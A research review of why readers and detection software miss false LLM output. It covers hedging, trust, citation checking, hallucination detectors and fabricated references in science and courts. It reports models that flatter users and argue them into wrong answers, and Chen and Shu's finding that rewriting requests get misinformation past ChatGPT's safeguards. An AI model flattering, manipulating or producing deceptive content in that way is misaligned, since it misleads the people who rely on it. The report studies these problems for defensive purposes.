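If a reader sees one right answer and one wrong answer, picked at random, hedging alone is little help in finding the wrong one. In about 22% of such pairs, only the wrong answer has a hedge, so the reader picks correctly. In about 8%, only the right answer has one, so the reader picks incorrectly. In the other 70%, both answers or neither have a hedge, and the reader has to guess. Overall, the reader succeeds about 57% of the time. On the study's finer three-level scale, this probability (the AUROC) was 0.56, barely better than chance.

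The models usually didn't flag their guesses at incomplete questions either. They hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of their wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. They mentioned the missing context or stated their assumptions in only 5.7% of their answers to incomplete questions.

These figures may overstate the problem somewhat. The researchers instructed the models to answer "accurately and concisely", and a model answering briefly may omit hedges before anything else. The two raters also agreed poorly on the hedging at first and had to score it again. Results varied by model too. Gemma 4 left 61% of its wrong answers unhedged, and Nemotron 3 Super left 83%. But even with Gemma 4, a reader who doubted only the hedged answers would miss most of the errors.

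### How well readers judge answers

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well people can judge whether a model's answer is right. They showed participants a question with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. They also recorded the probability the model assigned to its answer, but didn't show participants that number. The table shows how well the participants' estimates and the model's probabilities each separated right answers from wrong ones, again as an AUROC.

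| Model and questions | Model's own probabilities | Readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' probabilities therefore contained a good deal of information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but very little of it reached the readers. These models are long out of date, but readers have probably changed less than models.

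Participants were also overconfident on the multiple-choice questions, though the choice of questions may explain part of this. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many on which the models were unsure, and the models got only about half of the set right. Someone who expects a chatbot to be right 80% of the time would look overconfident here even if 80% were a fair estimate for everyday questions. The choice of questions doesn't as easily explain why participants were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

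A second experiment varied the length of the explanations. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the briefest stated only the answer and the model's confidence in it. Readers trusted longer explanations more but were no better at spotting errors in them, scoring 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the briefest.

Length can't fully explain this trust, however. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) gave 300 lay participants answers to medical questions from an online forum, some written by doctors and others by a language model. The two kinds didn't differ significantly in length, averaging roughly 40 to 47 words. Participants guessed the source correctly only about half the time. They rated the model's low-accuracy answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers,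 and were about as willing to follow them.

"Low accuracy" here means that most of the four physicians' verdicts on an answer were "maybe" or worse, so not every such answer was false. The comparison also favors the model because the doctors had typed their replies quickly. One reply, on how to tape an athlete's fingers, is full of misspellings. Participants found the model's answers easier to understand and may have taken clear writing as a sign of sound medical advice, but the study didn't test this separately.

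### Citations

A citation seems to give readers a better reason to trust an answer than good prose does, because they can check it. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 303 participants saw ChatGPT answers with zero, one or five citations. Participants trusted answers with citations more, and one citation raised trust as much as five. Some participants saw random citations, which were taken from other people's questions and had nothing to do with the answer. Their trust was lower than with relevant citations, but the researchers report that it was still higher than with none.

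In one study, participants could see where a citation led by holding the mouse over it, but they did this for only 193 of 1,976 answers, or just under 10%. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, participants in another study scanned citations for outlets such as the *New York Times* or CNN as a shortcut to judging credibility. A familiar name is some evidence that a source is good, but much weaker evidence that the source supports the answer.

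Experts can be misled too, even when they read the sources. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, first alone and then with a model that cited medical literature. They judged whether each source supported the model's answer before settling on their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% alone to 82.6% with the model. The next table shows what they did when only the physician or only the model was initially right.

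| Situation | At least one source seemed to support the model | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: physician switched to the model's answer | 77% (93 of 121) | 34% (17 of 50) |
| Physician right, model wrong: physician kept the right answer | 35% (8 of 23) | 92% (23 of 25) |

Relying on the citations was a good policy overall. The model was right on 93% of the questions where most of the physicians who rated them thought the sources supported its answer, and on 66% of the others. But relying on citations also led physicians to give up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases where a source seemed to support a wrong one. These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues didn't assign the support at random, so a physician already half convinced by the answer may have read the source more generously.

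### How often people check

Outside experiments, people rarely follow the links. The Pew Research Center found that Google users clicked a link inside an AI summary in 1% of visits to pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% on pages without a summary. In a Reuters Institute survey of 27 markets, which The Decoder summarizes, 4% of respondents said they always or often click through from chatbots to the original sources, compared with 19% for search engines. Part of that gap exists because fewer people use chatbots for news.

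Other figures are higher. Reeves (2026), writing for a publishers' association in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, describes an Ipsos study in which one in four British ChatGPT users said they click links. A different study, also reported by The Decoder, found that users opened a second source in 38% of sessions with a Google AI summary and looked more carefully at health and finance questions. These rates count different things (visits, people and sessions), and the second source may not be one the summary cited. A low click rate also doesn't prove that trust is misplaced, since some answers, such as a museum's opening hours, rarely need checking.

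Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, looked more directly at who checks a chatbot's answers and when. They gave 199 people six hard factual questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the page and a search button under it. Three of the six answers were wrong. A browser extension recorded the pages participants opened, so the researchers didn't have to rely on what people remembered or admitted.

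Of the 199 participants, 82 consulted ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. Whether the chatbot's answer was right had no measurable effect on who checked. General trust in chatbots had the most influence, although people also searched somewhat more when they thought a question would be hard for the chatbot. Most participants thus followed a fixed habit, and those who never checked had no protection against the occasional bad answer.

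Checking didn't help much in this experiment. People who visited a larger number of ordinary websites were no more accurate, perhaps because the researchers had taken the chatbot's wrong answers from common misleading search results. Anyone who searched was likely to find the same mistake.

### Whether an authoritative tone is to blame

Many accounts of overreliance blame the authoritative tone of chatbots, as OWASP did in 2023, and tone does have an effect. Steyvers and colleagues had models begin their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and readers' confidence rose clearly with each step. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment in which people's confidence in their own judgement followed the confidence an AI system expressed, and stayed high after the system was gone.

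Most wrong answers give no clear sign of doubt, but few sound especially authoritative. In *Wrong with Confidence*, 73.2% of wrong answers were plain statements or had a mild qualifier such as "likely", and only 2.1% used words like "definitely". Readers are less likely to notice that a warning is missing than to notice an explicit claim of certainty.

People also defer to machines that don't write prose. Psychologists call this automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. It includes acting on wrong advice and failing to act because the system raised no alarm. Researchers first described it in aviation, well before chatbots existed. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) reports that a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey explained it largely by how people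 divide their attention.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. For each mammogram, they saw only a category supposedly suggested by a new AI product, with no explanation to persuade them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

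The review adds that fluent language may well worsen automation bias, but none of the studies it found had tested this directly. Jones and colleagues have since come close to doing so. Their participants answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and facts, then discussed five of them with a model. In the first four discussions, the model argued either always for the right answer or always for the wrong one. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the table shows how often it persuaded them.

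| Experiment | Participants learned the right answer each time | Model had always been right | Model had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, conversation | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2, conversation | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3, conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3, conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| 3, one-line hint | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| 3, one-line hint | No | 19% | 16% |

The percentages are lower in the third experiment because the last question was the one the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence. The first two experiments used questions that participants felt unsure of.

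Across the whole third experiment, conversations changed 42% of answers and one-line hints changed only 17%. The conversations clearly had more effect, but not necessarily because of their tone. In them the model also gave reasons and replied to objections, while the hints only stated the answer.

Participants also trusted a model much less after it had been wrong, but only if they learned the right answer after each question. Without that feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not reduce their trust. The 10-point difference in favour of the bad model in the third experiment could be chance. Participants in the second experiment rated the bad model as wrong more often than the good one, but they followed it just as much.

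Jones and colleagues found that participants' trust in chatbots mostly started high and fell when they saw errors. In a fourth experiment, GPT-5 won 83% of the first disagreements, before it had any record in the experiment, compared with 50% for human advisers. Nearly all the participants could tell that GPT-5 was an AI, so some may have trusted it because of good experiences with chatbots elsewhere.

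Not checking a chatbot's answers can be sensible. If a chatbot is right 96% of the time and each check takes three minutes, a user spends 75 minutes checking, on average, for every error found. For most questions this isn't worth it, and checking becomes less worthwhile as the model improves.

Users can lose much of the benefit of a more accurate chatbot if they check its answers less. Suppose a chatbot is wrong 10% of the time and its user catches half of the errors, so 5% of the answers mislead the user. If the user switches to a chatbot that is wrong 4% of the time and stops checking, 4% of the answers mislead them. The chatbot's error rate has fallen by more than half, but the share of answers that mislead the user has fallen by only a fifth. The result is even worse if the chatbot was that accurate only on easy questions and the user trusts it just as much on hard ones.

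Convenience has an effect separate from tone and track record. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that users defer to a system more as its output becomes harder to verify. Pew's figures fit this, since people click less when an answer is already on the page. But even when Yazan and colleagues put a search button under the answer, almost a third of their participants never opened an ordinary website.

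An authoritative tone makes readers more likely to believe false output, but they can believe it without that tone. A model that was convenient to use and had a good record would probably still mislead many people when it was wrong, even if it didn't sound authoritative.

### Warm and flattering models

A friendly manner may persuade readers as effectively as an authoritative one. Yazan and colleagues gave half their participants a warm chatbot that opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis, and gave the rest a neutral one. Both chatbots used prepared answers containing the same facts. When the answers were wrong, the odds of participants agreeing were roughly twice as high with the warm chatbot, after adjusting for other differences. The effect wasn't statistically clear across all the answers combined, and warmth didn't clearly lower participants' accuracy, so the study needs repeating.

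Flattery also raises trust. Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) rated a model that flattered them as more capable and more moral. Jones and colleagues found in their experiments that flattering the participant was the tactic most closely associated with winning the argument, but they didn't assign tactics at random.

Training a model to be warm can also make its answers less accurate. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that such training raised error rates by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions and by 11.0 points when the user had stated a belief. A warm model may therefore make more errors, and readers may be more likely to accept them.

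### When readers do doubt

Readers aren't helpless. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study kept their own right answer 92% of the time when no source seemed to support the model, which is far from blind deference. Shekar and colleagues' participants trusted the model's accurate answers more when they believed that a doctor had given them, so the label "AI" still costs an answer some credibility. (*Beyond the Steeper Curve* cites an experiment with the opposite result, in which merely knowing that advice came from an AI made people rely on it too much.)

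Some low rates of people accepting wrong AI advice are less reassuring than they look, because they are calculated over cases that include correct advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that pathology experts dropped a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in about 7% of assessments (38 of 560), but that total includes all the assessments in which the advice was right and this mistake was impossible. Counted the same way, the physicians studied by Chanda and colleagues went from right to wrong in 3% of their decisions. But when the model was wrong and the physicians had started out right, they gave way in 17 of 48 cases (35%).

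A trial in real clinics, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors with and without a chatbot's help. This is good evidence that the doctors weren't copying its text, but it doesn't show what they would have done with a wrong assessment. German trainee doctors in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* mostly said that the decision remained theirs, and one ruled out ever simply adopting an AI's answer. But three trainees recalled cases in which they had come close to being strongly swayed.

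Knowledge of the subject also helps. In the third of Jones and colleagues' experiments, participants without feedback discussed several questions they had felt sure about with the model. When they disagreed, the model won 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. One-line hints produced no such difference, so the conversation seems to have given people something to test against what they knew. On questions participants felt unsure of, the model was no more likely to win when it was right.

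Readers respond to doubt when a model expresses it. Steyvers and colleagues worked out what would happen if a model opened with "I am not sure" only when it assigned its answer a low probability. Readers became noticeably better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers didn't improve, because they knew too little about the subjects and the experiment gave them no other sources to consult.

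## Why false output is hard to detect at scale

Readers miss many errors and rarely check sources, so publishers and developers have turned to software that flags suspect output. This software may check whether an AI wrote a text, whether a claim in it is false, or whether the model was unsure of the claim. These are separate questions, though people often confuse them. A scientist may use a chatbot to polish a true paragraph, a propagandist may write a lie by hand, and a model may repeat a common misconception without showing any uncertainty.

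### Authorship, truth and uncertainty

Detectors of AI writing look for language models' habits of style, such as overusing certain words. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimated the amount of AI-assisted writing in the abstracts on arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before journals publish them. Fields with more AI-assisted writing also had more references to papers that don't exist (a correlation of 0.44). An estimate like this works best for large collections, where the quirks of individual writers average out. It is much weaker evidence about a single author, who may just write in that style. Even proof that a model wrote a text wouldn't show whether the text was true.

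A program needs outside evidence to judge whether a claim is true. A typical fact-checking program splits an answer into separate claims, searches the web for each one, and has a language model decide whether the results support it. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built a similar program around Claude 4 Sonnet to check names, dates, citations and other specifics. To test it, they inserted 904 errors into 100 passages paraphrased from Wikipedia. The program found 729 of the errors (80.6%) but wrongly flagged 15.8% of the details they had not changed. Checking is also expensive, because a single sentence can contain dozens of claims that each need several searches.

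Uncertainty is easier to measure, since it takes only several answers to the same question. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, had models answer each question ten times and then sorted the answers by meaning. Two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. In the simplest version of the method, p is the share of answers in a group, and the semantic entropy is a sum over all the groups:

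semantic entropy = −Σ p × ln p

If ten answers fall into groups of five, three and two, the entropy is about 1.03. If all ten mean the same thing, it is 0. A high value suggests that the model is guessing. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for a measure that ignored meaning. (Kalai and colleagues' method of answering twice and abstaining if the answers differ is a cruder version of the same idea.)

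The sorting can go wrong when answers differ only in detail. Asked about the launch of BSkyB's digital television service, a model sometimes answered 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. The program treated these as different answers and flagged a correct one.

### Probes of a model's internal state

A probe looks for uncertainty inside the model instead of comparing its answers. It is a small classifier that reads the numbers in one of the model's layers as the model produces each word:

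probability of hallucination = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of numbers from the layer, w and b are weights fitted to labelled examples, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Obeso and colleagues used their fact-checking program to label the examples. On long answers by Llama-3.3-70B, their probe scored 0.87, against 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy adapted to long text. The probe also runs while the model writes, with almost no extra computation. But it needs access to the model's internals, which users of most commercial models don't have, and it can reproduce the labelling program's mistakes.

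Some published scores for probes are too high to trust. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detection methods on six collections of questions. In four of the collections, the text that the model reads contains both the right answer and a false one. On one of these, HaluEval, a crude comparison of the answers' wording scored 0.98 without using any model's internal states. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports scores of at least 0.997 for probes on HaluEval questions, which is much less impressive given that the wording comparison scored nearly as high.

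The other two collections contain answers that models wrote freely. On one, HaluBench, the best probes still scored about 0.91. On the other, RAGTruth, every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57, about the same as guessing. RAGTruth tests whether an answer matches the documents the model received, not whether the answer is true. Belikova and Rykov (2026) warn in *Mycelium* that benchmarks define hallucination so differently that scores on one are a poor guide to performance on another.

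Probes may also fail on material unlike their training examples. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that every method it tested did no better than chance on such material, and recommended looking for narrower kinds of error in specific stretches of text. Obeso and colleagues' probe does roughly this, which may be why it also worked on short trivia answers and on mathematics, which it was not trained on.

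### Errors that repeat

Semantic entropy can help detect an invented answer, such as a stranger's birthday, because the model will often invent a different one when asked again. But if the model has learned a common misconception, it may repeat it every time, and the semantic entropy will then be 0, as it would be for a well-known fact. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They designed their method for arbitrary errors, which they call confabulations (a narrower sense of the word than NIST's).

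In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how repeated errors affect detection. They sampled 15 extra answers to each question and called an error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original answer. The table shows how well different methods separated self-consistent and other errors from right answers, for Llama-3.1-8B on science questions.

| Method | AUROC, self-consistent errors | AUROC, other errors |
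|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's words | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Probe | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Probe with a second model | 0.87 | 0.94 |

Semantic entropy fails on repeated errors almost by definition. Its score can even fall below 0.5, because right answers sometimes vary a little while repeated errors never do. The probe also did worse on these errors, which is more informative because it suggests that they look more like knowledge inside the model as well.

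In the Qwen and Llama families, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many or slightly more self-consistent errors, in which a model repeats the same wrong answer. If newer models follow the same pattern, consistency checks will catch a shrinking share of their mistakes.

A second model can help detect errors if it makes different mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), two models judged the same set of claims, and 13.3% of the false ones were accepted by both. Probes cut this to 9.1%, but only because each probe was more accurate.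 The probes' mistakes were at least as correlated as the models' mistakes.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 checked whether other models' work met a list of requirements, and their errors overlapped by only 16% to 21%. But that task isn't fact-checking, and a low overlap doesn't show that the errors are independent, because the overlap expected by chance depends on how often each model errs. A second model is useful, but agreement between two models is weaker evidence than agreement between two people who looked the matter up separately.

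### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when nearly all the answers are true. Suppose a chatbot gives one million answers, 2% of which are false, and a detector catches 90% of the false answers but wrongly flags 5% of the true ones. The detector would flag 18,000 false answers and 49,000 true ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
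| False answers | 18,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| True answers | 49,000 | 931,000 | 980,000 |
| Total | 67,000 | 933,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 27% of the flagged answers are false. If a person needs three minutes to review each flagged answer, reviewing them all takes 3,350 hours. The detector has some use, since only 0.2% of the answers it leaves unflagged are false, compared with 2% of all answers. But deleting every flagged answer would remove 49,000 true ones.

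The same detector's alarms are much more reliable where errors are common. If 20% of the answers were false, 82% of its alarms would be correct. If the developer improved the model until only 1% were false, the figure would drop to 15%. The AUROC would be the same in all three cases because it doesn't depend on how common errors are, so a high score in a test with equal numbers of true and false answers can be misleading.

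Real audits run into this problem. *HalluPeer* (2026) found 20 genuine hallucinations among 1,161 peer reviews for an AI conference. Its best detector caught all 20 but had a false-alarm rate of 22.1%, or about 250 false alarms, so only about 7% of its alarms were correct. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education papers, checked 464 suspicious references by hand and could confirm that 30 were invented.

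Faulty detection software can make the problem much worse by reporting invented citations where there are none. In January 2026, Kemal İlter reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced. After a reader questioned this result, İlter repeated the audit and withdrew the figure. İlter (2026) explains in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* that the original program had read the references from PDF files, where missing spaces joined identifiers to the text after them, and had mistaken fragments of tables for citations. None of the 939 citations the program flagged was an invented reference.

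Using the papers' source files, İlter found 13 invented references among 9,012, or 0.14%. Nine were in papers from which the original program had extracted no citations. Most of the 13 combined parts of real publications, such as a real system's name with the wrong authors and venue. Two had the correct identifier of the paper they distorted, so a program that only looked up identifiers would have approved them.

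### Chen and Shu's experiment

In 2023 it was still unclear whether falsehoods written by a model are harder to spot than those written by people. Chen and Shu (2023) tested this in *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?* They had ChatGPT paraphrase false news items written by people, rewrite them to be more convincing, or expand a sentence or so into a full story. They also had ChatGPT write news without any facts to work from, which led it to invent them. Ten people recruited online then judged whether each item was factual, without looking anything up, and GPT-4 did the same. The table shows how often they recognized the items as false.

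| Origin of the false item | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | 40.7% | 48.6% |
| Paraphrased by ChatGPT | 38.4% | 41.7% |
| Rewritten to be more convincing | 24.2% | 34.8% |
| Expanded from a short extract | 21.4% | 22.0% |
| Invented by ChatGPT | 9.6% | 10.0% |

Paraphrasing did little to hide the falsehoods from people, but rewriting and expansion made them much harder to spot. GPT-4 also did worse on the ChatGPT versions here, though it did slightly better on some of them in a collection of celebrity gossip. The invented stories weren't based on the human-written ones, so the low figures in the last row may partly reflect what the stories were about, since a reader has little chance of noticing a wrong date in a story about an unremarkable event.

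Every item in the test was false, which is a serious weakness because someone who answered "false" every time would have scored 100%. The results can't show whether ChatGPT's style made people worse at telling truth from falsehood or more inclined to believe everything. Jones and colleagues' later experiments, which included true answers, fit the second explanation better, because GPT-5 was more persuasive than people whether it was right or wrong.

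Chen and Shu also found that ChatGPT rejected nearly all direct requests for misinformation, but never refused to paraphrase, rewrite or expand a false item, or to write news without being given facts. They called this last case an "unintentional jailbreak", because an ordinary user gets false content past the safeguards without trying to. The term is misleading because a jailbreak overcomes a refusal, and ChatGPT had no reason to refuse an innocent request for a news story. A filter that looks for bad intent won't catch such a request either.

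### Invented references in published papers

Invented references have spread through the scientific literature even though they are among the easiest falsehoods to detect, since large databases list most papers that exist.

Zhao and colleagues checked 111 million references in four collections of papers. Some references couldn't be matched to a real title even before ChatGPT, so they treated that share as ordinary error and counted only the increase since then as hallucination. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes an audit for *The Lancet* in which Maxim Topaz and colleagues at Columbia University instead looked for individual invented references. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) reports that *Nature* and a software company screened about 4,000 publications and checked the 100 most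 suspicious by hand. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe examined three leading conferences on language processing in *HalluCitation Matters* (2026).

| Source | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 2025 | About 147,000 invented references (estimate) |
| Topaz and colleagues, in CIDRAP | January 2023 – February 2026 | 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers |
| Naddaf and Quill | 2025 | Over 110,000 publications with an invalid reference (rough estimate) |
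| Sakai and colleagues | 2024–2025 | Nearly 300 papers, most from 2025 |

All the studies that tracked the problem over time found a steep rise. In Topaz's audit, one paper in 2,828 contained an invented reference in 2023, and one in 277 did in the first seven weeks of 2026. The absolute numbers are much less certain. Zhao and colleagues estimated 8,140 invented references in August 2025 alone for PubMed Central, the archive that Topaz audited, which is about twice what Topaz found in three years.

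Much of this gap probably comes from the methods. Topaz's team kept only references with a PubMed identifier, according to the letter quoted in beSpacific's *Fabricated citations*, and many invented references won't have one. The team also had to be strict about false alarms because, as Topaz told 林 (2026) in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, even a tiny error rate would produce masses of them across 97 million references. Wrongly flagging one real reference in a thousand would have produced about 97,000. After several rounds of filtering, 91% of the references the system flagged as invented were in fact invented.

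Zhao and colleagues' estimate could be too high if ordinary matching errors have become more common since 2022, for example because people cite more obscure sources. It could also be too low, because they counted only invented titles. *Nature*'s figure is the roughest because it extends 65 confirmed cases from five large publishers to some seven million publications, and the reporters checked only the 100 most suspicious papers in the sample.

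Invented references get into papers through routine tasks such as formatting citations and polishing text. In July 2026 the journal *PNAS* retracted a commentary on the ageing brain whose authors had used Microsoft Copilot to turn a list of PubMed identifiers into formatted references. *谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026) reports that most of the dozen or so references couldn't be found in public databases. Topaz began his audit after a journal editor found an invented reference in a commentary he had polished with a chatbot, even though he had checked the references.

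Existing checks stop only some nonexistent references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of those in papers submitted to arXiv get past its moderators. When biology preprints with such references later appeared in journals, 85.3% of the references were still there. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team flagged remained uncorrected.

An invented reference becomes harder to detect once it is in print. Google Scholar builds entries from the reference lists of papers, so it contains a growing number of works that exist only as citations. Someone who looks up an invented title may find an entry and conclude that the work is real. Zhao and colleagues' own method accepts a title if Google Scholar shows that several papers have cited it, so it would accept a widely copied fake.

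### False pages in search results

The same thing can happen on the wider web when a chatbot writes a false claim, someone publishes it, and another chatbot finds the page and cites it. Models may also learn the claim if developers include the page in their training text. Retrieval can also make varying errors consistent. If a model finds the same false page every time, its answers will agree and their semantic entropy will be low. A second model that uses the same search engine may then confirm the error.

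Some websites seem to exist mainly for chatbots to find. The best-known case is the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin sites that republish propaganda in many languages and attract few human readers. NewsGuard reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. A small study published later that year in the Harvard Kennedy School *Misinformation Review* found that chatbots repeated such claims in only 5% of their answers and referred to the network's sites in 8%.

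The disagreement is partly about the cause. NewsGuard argues that the network succeeds by flooding the web with articles. The Harvard journal's study instead attributes its success to gaps in reliable coverage, which leave a propaganda site among the few pages on an obscure topic. If that is right, the network matters little for well-reported events and more for obscure claims, which readers are also least able to check. The rate at which chatbots repeat a claim can't show which explanation is correct, because the same claim often appears on ordinary news sites and social media too.

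## What harm false output has done

A false answer does damage only when somebody acts on it. Courts, tribunals and doctors have established that some losses and injuries followed from a chatbot's answer. Plaintiffs have alleged other harms in lawsuits that ended without a ruling or are still undecided. Most published examples are errors that someone caught in time or that nobody is known to have acted on.

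### Legal and professional work

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in New York, claiming that a serving cart had injured his knee on a flight. In March 2023 his lawyers filed a brief citing several court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers, Steven Schwartz, did the research and had not found the decisions anywhere else. Another, Peter LoDuca, signed the brief without checking them. Avianca's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find the cases, and the judge ordered LoDuca to produce copies. Schwartz used ChatGPT again to get them, and the lawyers filed the text it generated.

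In June 2023, in *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He found that they had acted in bad faith, largely because they stood by the invented cases after Avianca had questioned them. He also dismissed Mata's claim, but only because Mata had sued too late under the treaty on international air travel. The invented cases wasted a good deal of other people's time but didn't affect that outcome.

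The story made news worldwide. Willison (2025), in the blog post *AI Hallucination Cases*, recalls naively assuming that the publicity would keep other lawyers from making the same mistake. It didn't, and Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, notes that court orders, ethics opinions and training courses haven't stopped it either.

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps the best-known count of legal decisions involving AI hallucinations. His *AI Hallucination Cases* lists decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, plus a few in which nobody confirmed the use of AI. The list had 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher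 tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

Charlotin's total more than tripled in eleven months, but the number of new cases per quarter seems to be falling. He counts 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. These add up to 1,390, while the total grew by 1,622, so more than 200 of the additions must be older decisions that he found late.

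Cases found late also make the most recent quarters look better than they were. Vaquill (2026), a legal software company, recorded Charlotin's total as 2,184 cases on 10 October. He added 150 over the next six weeks but had only 117 for the whole fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the added cases belonged to earlier periods. Some of the decline will probably disappear as he finds more cases.

Charlotin credits the decline mostly to better models and tools, and doesn't think there are that many cases. That is fair given how many cases courts handle, but his list includes only fabrications that a court noticed and wrote about. The list also covers the United States best, because court records are easier to get there, so it is a poor guide to which countries have the worst problem.

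Counts of British cases depend heavily on the criteria used. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) had listed 100 cases by October, but it covers the whole United Kingdom and includes suspected cases.

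People without lawyers are responsible for most of the British cases, according to a *Guardian* report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026). The report also describes a senior crown prosecutor who cited a nonexistent case to the High Court. The *Guardian* understood that the reference came from an AI response during an internet search, so a lawyer can make this mistake without opening a chatbot. Two judges called the prosecutor's explanation unsatisfactory.

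AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that people who filed invented material had most often used chatbots. Specialist legal research tools also hallucinate, even though they retrieve real documents. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues in which the rates were 17% to 33%.

Recent sanctions have varied with how much each lawyer was to blame. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found three lawyers at fault for a brief with invented authorities, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third, the local lawyer, had received the brief at the last minute and still took responsibility. A federal judge in Massachusetts imposed a heavier penalty on a California lawyer who had relied on fictitious cases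 in three filings, barring him from the case and ordering him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*.

*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who took the quotation marks off invented quotations in a brief but kept the false statements of law. Software that checks whether cited cases exist would not have caught those statements.

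The proven harm in these cases is mostly wasted time and money. Judge Linda Kevins of New York, quoted by AFP, says bogus opinions may also damage the reputation of the judges named on them. In a $21 million dispute in London between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister relied on a ruling that an AI had invented and attributed to a senior judge.

Invented cases can do more serious harm when a court relies on them. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a divorce case in the US state of Georgia, a trial judge signed an order, drafted by the husband's lawyer, that cited cases that didn't exist. The wife pointed out the fictitious cases in her appeal, and the Georgia Court of Appeals set the order aside and fined the lawyer $2,500. Two federal judges, in New Jersey and Mississippi, also withdrew error-filled rulings in 2025 and later said that members of their staff had used AI tools to draft them.

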